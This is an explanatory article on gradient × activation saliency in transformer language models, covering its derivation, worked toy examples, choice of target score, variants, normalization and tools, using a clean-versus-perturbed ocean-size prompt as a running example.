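# Layer-by-layer gradient × activation saliency and its use in comparing clean and perturbed prompts

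## What does it mean to ask which words in a prompt drive a model's answer?

Gradient × activation saliency estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to a language model's answer, layer by layer. At every layer, the model represents each word as a vector of numbers. Researchers multiply that vector by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which gives one score per word per layer. They can then compare the scores for an original prompt and an altered one to look for the words and layers behind a change in the answer.

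An invented pair of prompts makes the problem concrete. The original, or clean prompt, is a yes/no question:

> Is the Pacific Ocean larger than the Atlantic Ocean? Answer yes or no.

The altered version, or perturbed prompt, adds a misleading remark:

> Is the Pacific Ocean larger than the Atlantic Ocean? My teacher says the Atlantic is larger. Answer yes or no.

The correct answer to both prompts is yes, but suppose a model answers yes to the clean prompt and no to the perturbed one. Adding the remark changed the answer, since nothing else differed, but this doesn't show which words in the remark mattered or how. The word "teacher" may have caused the error, or "the Atlantic is larger" may have been enough alone. The remark may also have acted mainly by weakening the effect of words in the question. A saliency map, the table of scores for all the words, is one way to try to distinguish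 these cases.

### From tokens to an answer

Current language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that take in text and output a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a set of running sums, one for each token position. Each sum starts with the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. The layers then add to it. A layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. In symbols,

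$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^l$ is the hidden state (or activation) at position $i$ after layer $l$. The running sum itself goes by the name of residual stream.

The subscript $\le i$ matters for comparing prompts because attention brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. In the example, the remark comes after the question, so the question's tokens have the same hidden states in both prompts at every layer. The remark can affect the answer only through its own positions and later ones.

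After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

For the ocean question, only the logits for "yes" and "no" matter much. The ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" is $e^{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}$, so if the "yes" logit is higher by 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable. The difference $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ is therefore a natural target score, the single output number that the saliency map is used to explain.

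### What a gradient is, and what one backward pass yields

The gradient for a token's vector is a list of slopes, one for each number in the vector. Each slope is how much the target score changes per unit of change in that number, when only that number is changed by a tiny amount and the later layers recompute.

Backpropagation, the same algorithm used to train the model, removes the need to make these changes one at a time. It starts at the target score and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, computing the gradient at every hidden state on the way to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass therefore give the slopes for every token at every layer.

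Gradient saliency takes less computation than the alternatives. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) counts $n+1$ forward passes for blanking out each of $n$ tokens in turn and recording the change in the output. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores all input positions of current open models with a single backward pass. Computing how each number in the final hidden state depends on each number in the input would take one backward pass per dimension of that state, which has thousands of dimensions in these models.

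The drawback is that a slope describes the effect of a very small change in the vectors. No other word has a vector that close to the one for "Atlantic", so any real edit to the text moves the vectors much further than the change that the gradient measures.

### Three meanings of "the model attends to a word"

Papers and blog posts often report that a model "attends to" or "focuses on" some word. The phrase can refer to any of these:

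- **Attention weight:** how heavily one attention head, at one layer, draws on the word's position when it updates another position.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the target score would move if the word's vector changed slightly. The length of the gradient vector, the gradient norm, measures this.
- **Contribution:** how much the word's vector, as it actually stands, adds to the target score or takes away from it, relative to a baseline such as a vector of zeros. Gradient × activation is an estimate of this.

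Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Suppose a person's capital in ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. But if the person has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and $x_2$ only \$10,000 (the paper misprints the latter as \$1,000, though its total is correct). The investment with the smaller slope therefore makes the larger contribution. Slopes are useful for deciding what to change, which is why people who construct adversarial inputs use them, while contributions explain the result at hand.

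*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates the same point by applying plain gradients to a regression model. The gradients consistently gave each of three inputs with linear effects a relevance close to one. That is the correct slope, but it doesn't show how much a particular input value changed a particular prediction.

Contribution also has a sign, which the gradient norm lacks. With $z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$ as the target score, a negative contribution from "larger" in the teacher's remark would indicate that the token pushes the answer towards "no". A large gradient norm on the same token would only indicate that the answer is sensitive to small changes at that token.

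Researchers in this field use the same terms for different quantities. Bastings and Filippova reserve "saliency" for contribution and call the bare gradient "sensitivity", but the earliest saliency maps showed bare gradients. In *PromptRobust*, a benchmark of altered prompts, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) score words by gradient norm and call the method "Attention by Gradient", although it uses no attention weights. Anyone who reads that a typo "diverts the model's attention" therefore has to check which quantity the researchers computed.

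### Why attention weights are a different quantity

An attention head $h$ at layer $l$ adds the following to position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

Each weight $a_{i,j}$ multiplies a vector, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that the weights alone don't measure how large that vector is. A large weight on a tiny vector adds very little, so the weights can't be read directly as shares of importance, even though they are positive and sum to one. Each weight also belongs to a single head in a single layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 separate weights for the same pair of positions, and none of them reflects what later layers do with the information.

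Bastings and Filippova add that the vectors under the weights are already mixtures. By the middle of the model, the state at "Atlantic" holds material from the tokens before it, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on the word. Saliency with respect to the input embeddings avoids this, because it takes in the whole path from word to output. (A gradient × activation score at an inner layer avoids it only partly: it follows the rest of the path to the output, but it too starts from a mixed vector.)

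Raw attention maps are also hard to read because language models tend to put heavy attention on the first token of the sequence, a pattern known as an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this keeps the model from mixing information across positions too much. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first position suits this purpose because every later token can draw on it, but no other token can feed into it. In the ocean example, the first token is "Is", or a start-of-text marker in models that insert one. It would probably receive a good part of the attention in both versions of the prompt, though nobody would cite it as the reason for the answer.

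The experimental case against attention weights as a measure of word importance is older and somewhat weaker than people tend to assume. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this search for alternative weights changed them separately from the parameters that compute them, and so treated them as independent of the model. Their objection to the alternative weights seems fair. The lack of correlation still stands, but it can't by itself show which of the two measures is at fault. Most of this debate also concerned small recurrent text classifiers with one attention mechanism each, so it applies only loosely to transformers.

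The better argument against using attention to explain predictions is conceptual. Bastings and Filippova see no compelling reason for a developer who wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction to use attention, which was never designed to measure that, when saliency methods are. They still consider attention's role inside the model a good research subject. Liu and colleagues argue similarly that attention scores in current models are intuitive and take little compute, but don't directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

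### History: from pixels to words

The technique comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score for a class such as "dog". In a linear model, the weights would give this ranking. For a deep network, they approximated the class score with a linear function around the given picture, computed its slopes by backpropagation, and displayed their absolute values as a map. They credit Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar idea for Bayesian classifiers. They also used the maps to locate objects without training on object positions. This gave a top-5 error of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on positions.

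Within a year, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) brought saliency to text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, already multiplying gradients by activations. They trained a network on film reviews that built a vector for each sentence and then one for the whole review. They scored each word by the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at that embedding, and scored sentences the same way using the sentence vectors. Those vectors sit at an inner layer, so the layer-wise version of the score is about as old as the word-level one. To test the ranking, they kept only the top fifth of the sentences in each review and gave them to a separate, simpler classifier. It reached 82.84% accuracy, against 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences. This shows that the chosen sentences carry the sentiment, but not whether the network itself relied on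 them.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, returned to the gradient alone, applying it to word embeddings in sentiment classifiers. In "I hate the movie", "hate" scored highest in all three of their models. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", only the second clause scored high in their simplest recurrent model, yet the model correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When they ran the second clause alone, the model confidently labelled it positive, so the first clause must have decided the outcome despite its low scores. Changing the text revealed an error in the map, which is a good early reason not to trust a map of a single prompt.

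In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) gave the usual justification for gradient × input, that the product approximates how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They showed that an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, reduces to the same product in piecewise linear networks, and their derivation also gives activation times gradient for hidden units. But they proposed DeepLIFT as an alternative, because a gradient can be zero even where an input matters. Gradient × input remains a simple baseline for other methods, including in the work of Liu and colleagues.

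### Ways to change a prompt

Zhu and colleagues sort prompt changes by the level of text they affect and measure how much each kind lowers performance, as a share of the score on the clean prompt. Their benchmark doesn't include formatting changes or added claims, which other researchers study.

| Kind of change | The ocean question as an example | Average drop found by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
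| Typos | "Is the Pacfic Ocean larger…" | 17% and 21% (two methods) |
| Synonyms | "bigger" for "larger" | 31% and 33% (two methods) |
| Rewording of the whole prompt | "Of the Pacific and the Atlantic, is the former larger?" | 22% |
| Irrelevant added text | "and true is true" at the end | 11% and 12% (two methods) |
| Formatting | capitals, line breaks, spacing | none reported |
| Added claims | "My teacher says the Atlantic is larger." | none reported |

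Adversarial edits appear in several of these rows. A typo, a synonym or a string of nonsense is adversarial if someone searched for it because it makes the model fail. The typos and synonyms in the benchmark came from such searches, so the percentages probably overstate the effect of ordinary typos. They also don't show how widely the models differed. The average drop was 69% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and 8% for GPT-4, which was tested only on prompts built to make ChatGPT fail. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the figures shouldn't be used to judge how robust current models are.

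Some kinds of perturbation make it harder to compare saliency maps token by token. Swapping "larger" for "bigger" may leave every other token in place. But a typo often splits one token into several, and an added sentence shifts every token after it, so the clean and perturbed maps no longer line up.

The searches that Zhu and colleagues ran need only a model's responses, so they could include ChatGPT. Gradient × activation needs the hidden states and a backward pass, so outside researchers can use it only on models with published weights, such as the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models that Liu and colleagues tested. With a closed model, they can still delete a word and see whether the answer changes, using one query per word, but they can't inspect the intermediate layers.

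## How is the score computed at every token and layer?

For anyone with access to a model's weights, the score takes one line to define. Let $h_i^l$ be the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and let $s$ be the target score. Then

$$A_i^l = h_i^l \cdot g_i^l, \qquad g_i^l = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_i^l}$$

where $g_i^l$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to that state. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so a state with 4,096 entries ends up as a single number. At the embeddings, before any layer has run, the formula is ordinary gradient × input.

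*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to prompts that describe a patient and ask whether the risk of diabetes is high or low. The target score was positive when the model leaned towards HIGH, so positive token scores favour HIGH and negative ones favour LOW. Token scores are in the same units as the target, so if the target is a difference between two logits, a token with a score of 0.4 adds an estimated 0.4 to that difference.

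### Why multiply the gradient by the state?

Shrikumar and colleagues justified gradient × input as an estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero, and the same reasoning works at any layer. At a given layer, gradient × activation estimates how much the target score would drop if one token's state were set to zero and the later layers ran as usual.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, give the derivation in full. They treat the target score as a function $s(u)$ of whatever vector $u$ sits at that token and layer, with everything else in the prompt held fixed. Taylor's theorem relates the value at zero to the value at the actual state $h$:

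$$s(0) = s(h) - g \cdot h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H(\xi)\, h$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change, and $\xi$ is some point on the straight line between $h$ and zero. Rearranging gives the drop:

$$s(h) - s(0) = g \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\, h^\top H(\xi)\, h$$

The first term on the right is the gradient × activation score. If the target score were a linear function of the state, the second term would be zero and the gradient × activation score would exactly equal the drop. A positive gradient × activation score therefore estimates how far the target score would fall without the state, and a negative one estimates how far it would rise.

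The second term is the error. Zhao and colleagues bound it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta \lVert h \rVert^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature anywhere on the line from $h$ to zero. Nobody knows $\beta$ for a real model in advance, so the bound mainly shows what to worry about: the error can grow with the square of the state's length. (How large it is in practice is an empirical matter, which only real interventions can settle.)

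The estimate can be wrong, as in an invented example where the state has two entries and the target score is their product. At $h = (2, 1)$ the target is 2, and setting the state to zero lowers it to 0, a true drop of 2. The gradient at $h$ is $(1, 2)$, so the gradient × activation score is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$, twice the true drop.

Interactions between tokens cause a different problem. Suppose the target is the product of one number held at "teacher" and another held at "larger", say $3 \times 2 = 6$. Each token gets a score of 6, which is the correct drop in the target when that token alone is deleted. But the two scores add up to 12, while deleting both tokens lowers the target by only 6. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), who use a version of the score to weight tokens during training in *GRAIL*, accept as a limitation of their method that a first-order estimate doesn't account for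 interactions.

Zero is a slightly odd choice of baseline. Setting a state to zero differs from removing the word from the prompt, because the position still exists and later tokens can still attend to it. Replacing zero with another reference vector $r$ gives the score $g \cdot (h - r)$. If $r$ is the matching state from another prompt, this becomes attribution patching (up to sign), a method for comparing two prompts directly.

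### One backward pass for the whole table

The procedure is short:

1. Run the prompt through the model and store the hidden state of every token at the output of every layer.
2. Compute the target score from the logits at the last position, where the model is about to answer.
3. Run backpropagation from the target score, keeping the gradient at each stored state.
4. Take the dot product of each state with its gradient.
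5. Display the results as a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other.

A prompt of $T$ tokens in a model of $L$ layers has $TL$ separate gradients, and step 3 yields them all in one pass because backpropagation computes each layer's gradients from those of the layer above. Let $\Delta_j^l$ be what layer $l$ adds to the running sum at position $j$. The chain rule then gives

$$g_i^{l-1} = g_i^l + \sum_{j \ge i} \left( \frac{\partial \Delta_j^l}{\partial h_i^{l-1}} \right)^{\!\top} g_j^l$$

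The first term accounts for the state passing unchanged up the residual stream. The sum accounts for everything that layer $l$ computed from the state, both at the state's own position and at later positions that attended to it. Deep learning software normally discards each layer's gradients after using them, so Zhao and colleagues attach a hook to each layer's output, a small function that makes the software keep them.

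A toy model with two tokens, each with a single number as its state, illustrates the arithmetic. Token 1's state starts at 2 and never changes. Token 2's state starts at 1. Layer 1 adds half of token 1's state to it, and layer 2 adds a quarter of token 1's state. The target score is 4 times token 2's final state.

| | Token 1: state | Gradient | Score | Token 2: state | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
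| After layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Embeddings | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The forward pass fills in the states from the bottom row up, and the backward pass fills in the gradients from the top row down. After layer 2, token 1's state no longer affects the target score, so its gradient is 0. After layer 1, the state still feeds into layer 2, which gives $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. At the embeddings, it feeds into both layers, which gives $1 + 0.5 \times 4 = 3$. Each row of scores adds up to the target score of 10, but only because the toy model is linear. Ferrando and colleagues write the general first-order expansion as $\nabla f(x) \cdot x + b$. In a real model the constant $b$ can be large, so the scores aren't shares of the output.

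Token 1's score also falls from 6 to 0, although its state never changes, because by the top row its information has moved to token 2's position. A score at an inner layer therefore belongs to a position, not simply to a word.

Beyond the computation for the two passes, the procedure mainly requires memory. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a model with 32 layers and states of 4,096 entries, the states contain about 131 million numbers, and the gradients contain the same number. This is small compared with the model itself, but backpropagation also requires storing the intermediate results inside each layer.

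Papers number layers differently. The sample code in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) counts the embeddings as layer 0. The diabetes study shows maps for layers 0, 29 and 79 of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, so the study's layer 0 is the output of the first layer.

### The choice of target score changes the map

In step 2, the researcher chooses the target score, and this choice matters more than it seems. In the ocean example, the score could be the logit for "yes", the log-probability of "yes", or the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no".

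The trouble with a single logit is that many tokens raise the logits of several answers at once. Consider these invented scores for two tokens of the clean prompt:

| Token | Score for the "yes" logit | Score for the "no" logit | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| "larger" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

With the "yes" logit as the target, "Answer" scores nearly four times as high as "larger". "Answer" mostly signals that some answer is due, which raises both logits almost equally and so has little effect on the difference between them. With that difference as the target, "larger" scores far higher than "Answer". The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the third column is the first minus the second, and the same holds at every layer.

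*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this kind of target for language models, with the alternative answer called the foil. Its main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Plain gradient × input usually gives its highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token rules out any verb without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the verb was "barking". With the same prompt, model and prediction, "dog" is the token that favours "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" is the token that favours it when the foil is "walking".

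They also tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" against "herself". Here "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct, and they wrote rules to find the deciding word in 12 kinds of pair. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than plain scores did, and the plain scores didn't always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This is good evidence that contrastive maps match what a grammarian would expect, but weaker evidence that they match what the model does, because a model could in principle get the grammar right by using other words.

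The log-probability lies between the two other targets. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(\text{yes}) = \sum_v p(v)\, \big( \nabla z_{\text{yes}} - \nabla z_v \big)$$

which is a contrast with every token in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, this reduces to $p(\text{no})\, \nabla (z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$. The tokens keep the same ranking as with the logit difference, but the whole map shrinks as the model becomes confident. At 99% for "yes", every score is a hundredth of its value under the logit difference. A perturbation that only made the model less sure would therefore appear to make every token more important, which is a reason to prefer the logit difference when comparing prompts.

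The target is easy to get wrong, partly because models may answer "yes", "Yes" or " yes" with a leading space, which are separate tokens. In the diabetes study, Liu and colleagues added up the probabilities of all such variants of HIGH and of LOW, and used the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. They also checked that the two groups together held at least 98% of the probability in every run. This check is worth copying because, if the target compares two unlikely tokens, the saliency scores explain a choice that the model wasn't really making.

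The sign of the score can also flip unnoticed, because training code usually works with the loss, which is the negative log-probability. Tenney and colleagues' sample code differentiates a loss. This doesn't affect the gradient norm it computes, but anyone who adapts the code to the signed dot product will get positive scores for tokens that count against the answer.

Contrastive scores also depend on how the foil is chosen. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used the opposite option as the foil for questions with two possible answers. For arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, it used the correct answer as the foil when the model was wrong, and computed no contrastive score when the model was right. This rule suits explaining a model's mistakes, but it gives no score for correct answers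 to compare them with, so a study of clean and perturbed prompts needs a rule that provides a foil for both.

### Dot product, absolute value and norms

Researchers combine the same two vectors in several ways, and the results can disagree even about which of two tokens matters more. Take these two tokens, with states and gradients of two entries each:

- Token A has $h = (2, 1)$ and $g = (0.3, -0.2)$, so the entry-by-entry products are $0.6$ and $-0.2$.
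- Token B has $h = (1, -1)$ and $g = (-0.5, 0.1)$, so the products are $-0.5$ and $-0.1$.

| Variant | Formula | Token A | Token B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed dot product | $h \cdot g$ | 0.4 | −0.6 | A |
| Absolute value | $\lvert h \cdot g \rvert$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Norm of the elementwise product | $\lVert h \odot g \rVert_2$ | 0.63 | 0.51 | A |
| Gradient norm | $\lVert g \rVert_2$ | 0.36 | 0.51 | B |

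The signed dot product estimates that deleting A would lower the target by 0.4 and that deleting B would raise it by 0.6. Signed scores rank A higher as support for the answer, while absolute values rank B higher as an influence in either direction. Both rankings are correct, and which one is useful depends on the question. If a perturbed prompt has changed an answer from yes to no, the tokens of interest may well have large negative scores, and sorting from the highest signed score down would put them at the bottom.

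Pala and colleagues use the norm of the elementwise product, computed at the input embeddings. The norm squares the individual products before adding them, so they can't cancel. A's two products have opposite signs and partly cancel in the dot product, but both count in full towards the norm. The norm therefore measures the overall size of the products at a token and doesn't estimate the effect of deletion.

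The norm also depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which makes its rankings hard to interpret because that choice is arbitrary. Ferrando and colleagues point out that rotating a linear network's hidden representation and undoing the rotation in the next set of weights leaves the output unchanged. The same is largely true of the residual stream, since later layers read it through weight matrices. Rotating the axes so that one of them lies along A's state leaves the dot products at 0.4 and −0.6, but changes the norms from 0.63 and 0.51 to 0.40 and 0.46, so B now ranks above A.

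For the gradient norm, Yin and Neubig add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries (the L1 norm), while Tenney and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). Both norms depend on the scale of the states. If a layer's states were doubled and the next layer halved them again, the model would behave identically, but the gradient norm at the first layer would be half as large. The dot product wouldn't change, because the doubled state and the halved gradient cancel. This helps when comparing layers, whose states can differ greatly in size.

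The dot product and the gradient norm also have different contrastive forms. The contrastive dot product subtracts one map from another, as in the table of "yes" and "no" scores. The contrastive gradient norm is the length of the difference between two gradients. This is not the same as the difference between their lengths, and it can't be computed from two finished maps.

There is some evidence that the variants perform differently, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. Zhao and colleagues shortened models' written reasoning by keeping the highest-scoring tokens, retrained the models on the shortened text, and measured the accuracy of their answers. On grade-school arithmetic, their method reduced the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 2.4% and 1.3%, compared with 11.9% and 9.2% for a method based on the gradient norm. But the gradient-norm method used one late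 layer, while theirs combined all layers and added a second score based on inserting a token's state into a run without the reasoning. Multiplying by the state therefore probably explains some of the gap, but we can't tell how much. Wu and colleagues computed plain and contrastive versions of both gradient norm and gradient × input on the same prompts, and report that the methods gave significantly different values. The name "gradient-activation saliency" alone doesn't specify which formula was used. Pala and colleagues use it for the elementwise norm, but it would fit the signed dot product just as well.

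### Words and answers of several tokens

Each score belongs to a token, not a word, so if a tokeniser splits the misspelt "Pacfic" into "Pac" and "fic", the map has two scores for one word. Tenney and colleagues add the token scores together to get one score per word, and their tool can do the same for sentences, lines, paragraphs or any pattern the user defines.

The right way to combine signed dot products at a single layer is to add them. The sum is a first-order estimate of the drop from setting all the states in the group to zero at once, just as each score estimates the drop from zeroing one state. It omits interactions between the states, which are likely to be strong between fragments of the same word. Scores within a word can also cancel. If "Pac" has a score of 0.4 and "fic" has a score of −0.3, the word gets 0.1 and looks unimportant, although both fragments affect the answer.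 It therefore helps to check the token scores before concluding that a word has no effect.

Summed norms don't estimate the effect of deleting the tokens together, and they can only grow with the number of tokens. A word that a typo has broken into three fragments could score higher just because it has more pieces. Long sentences have the same advantage over short ones. Tenney and colleagues found informally that this wasn't a major problem in their examples, where short words and punctuation didn't get high scores and the important segments were still easy to spot. Averaging would remove the advantage, but it would dilute the contribution of a single decisive word in a long sentence.

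Answers of several tokens need a different target score. The usual solution is to append the answer to the prompt, run the model on the whole text, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$s = \sum_{k} \log p(a_k \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

One backward pass from this sum still covers every token and layer. Pala and colleagues use the negative of the sum as their loss, and Tenney and colleagues let the user choose which output tokens to include. Each answer token is conditioned on the earlier ones, so those earlier answer tokens receive part of the credit. In "Pacific Ocean", the model predicts "Ocean" largely from "Pacific", so the prompt gets less credit for "Ocean".

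Wu and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the first token of the answer. That works when the first token distinguishes the answers, as with "yes" and "no", but not for "The Pacific" and "The Atlantic". Both begin with "The", so the difference between the two targets is exactly zero. Comparing such answers takes two runs, one with each answer appended. The prompt's hidden states are identical in both runs because they don't depend on later tokens, so subtracting one map from the other over the prompt's tokens gives the contrastive score.

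### Putting scores on a common scale

Pala and colleagues found that a few tokens had scores several orders of magnitude above the others, which would make the rest look blank on a linear colour scale. They took the logarithms of the scores, rescaled the results to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and clipped them to between 0.5 and 5. This suits their purpose of weighting tokens in training, but it is less suited to a signed map because negative numbers have no logarithm.

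Even so, they had to correct some positions by hand. The final answer's own tokens often scored low, so they gave these the maximum weight. The formatting marker just before the answer could score high merely because it was close to the answer, so they reset its weight to neutral. They also reset the weights of tokens after the answer, which can't affect it and score close to zero.

Normalizing signed scores by dividing them by their total can flip their signs. For example, if tokens A and B have scores of 0.4 and −0.6, the total is −0.2, and dividing by it gives −2 and 3. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values preserves the signs.

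Subtracting the mean causes a subtler problem. Zhao and colleagues standardise their scores across the tokens of each text, so zero means an average token. They only need a ranking, which standardising doesn't change. On a map, though, a token that supports the answer a little less than average would get a negative value and appear to oppose it. In Wu and colleagues' saliency maps, white marks the average score, so a bluish token may still have a positive score. The diabetes study centres its colours on zero, so they still show whether a score is positive or negative. Its map also omits the fixed text of the chat format, which the model still processed, so any large scores on those tokens aren't shown.

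A map that covers many layers can use a separate scale for each layer or a single scale for the whole grid. Dividing each layer's scores by the largest absolute score in that layer makes the pattern within every layer visible, but a layer where all the scores are tiny then looks as important as any other. A single scale keeps scores comparable across layers, but rows with small scores are nearly blank. It seems best to show the single scale first, and to use separate scales only to see which tokens stand out within a layer.

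Some researchers combine the layers' scores into one score per token. A plain sum doesn't correspond to any sensible deletion, because the state at layer 10 already contains most of the state at layer 9 and the sum counts the shared part twice. Zhao and colleagues use a weighted sum. They weight each layer by how far its additions to the residual stream point towards the correct answer's row in the unembedding matrix, averaged over tokens, with negative values set to zero. In one test on competition mathematics, replacing these weights with equal ones lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how much of the reasoning the researchers kept.

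The weights were concentrated in the late layers, with many middle layers close to zero. A score collapsed this way therefore mostly reflects the late layers and could miss a perturbation that affects only the middle of the model. The weights also depend on the text and the answer, so they would differ between two prompts, and a token's total might change only because the weights did. Keeping the layers separate avoids both problems.

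### Software

Sequence Salience, a tool by Tenney and colleagues, shows gradient norm or gradient × input as a heatmap over the text, and can display two prompts side by side. It is part of the open-source Learning Interpretability Tool and comes with ready-made code for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. Captum is a general interpretability library for PyTorch, Inseq is a toolkit for models that generate text, and Ecco is a library for explaining transformer language models that also displays scores over the text.

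Sequence Salience scores only the input embeddings, so a layer-by-layer map takes some extra code. Tenney and colleagues' sample program passes each layer's output through a function that the user can supply, but it records only the embeddings and computes only the gradient norm. Computing gradient × activation at every layer requires recording every layer's output and replacing the norm with the dot product of gradient and activation.

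## What does a score at an inner layer say about a token?

A saliency map shows each score next to a word, but after the embedding layer each score is for the model's state at that word's position, which also holds information from other tokens. Suppose the last "larger" in the perturbed ocean prompt, at the end of the teacher's remark, has a score of −1.2 at layer 15. The score covers everything the model has stored at that position by then, which could include the word "larger", the whole claim that the Atlantic is larger, or the fact that a teacher made the claim.

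### How much of the word is left at its position?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They used BERT, an older 12-layer transformer in which every position can draw on the text both before and after it. For each hidden state, they computed how strongly it depended on each input token, as a share of its dependence on all of them:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

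Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $h_j^l$ is the state at position $j$ after layer $l$. (They call this share a contribution, but it uses gradient norms, so it is really a share of sensitivity.)

On 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens, a token's median share of the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An equal split between 58 tokens would give each about 1.7%, so the original token still contributes far more than a typical one. But at the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases. Nearby tokens generally had the most influence, and distant tokens gained influence in the deeper layers.

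Across layers, a word's identity is preserved better than its share of the hidden state. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input embeddings, then looked for the closest token in the same text. At the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. Without the trained map, the lookup worked well only up to about layer 4.

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) give an example of the decline in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. In a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, they listed the vocabulary entries closest to the state at the word "ashamed". The closest entry was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9. At layer 10 it was a marker that BERT uses to separate texts, and by layer 11 "ashamed" was no longer among the five closest. This is consistent with the 93%, because a state can still identify its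 word after the model has changed how it stores the information.

It is usually possible to tell which word a position started with. But the score doesn't measure that word's effect, because the dot product runs over the whole state and can't separate the word from everything added to it.

These percentages wouldn't hold for the models that answer prompts, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first token's state therefore contains nothing from other tokens, while states near the end of the prompt can contain information from almost all of it. This makes scores on late tokens the least reliable as scores for the words at those positions.

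### Two earlier responses

One response is to accept that scores belong to positions and to study where a model stores information. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a separate small classifier on each layer of BERT to detect some property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb. The classifier's input was the average of the token states at that layer. They then scored each token by

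$$\frac{\partial y_c^l}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}^l} \cdot h_i^l$$

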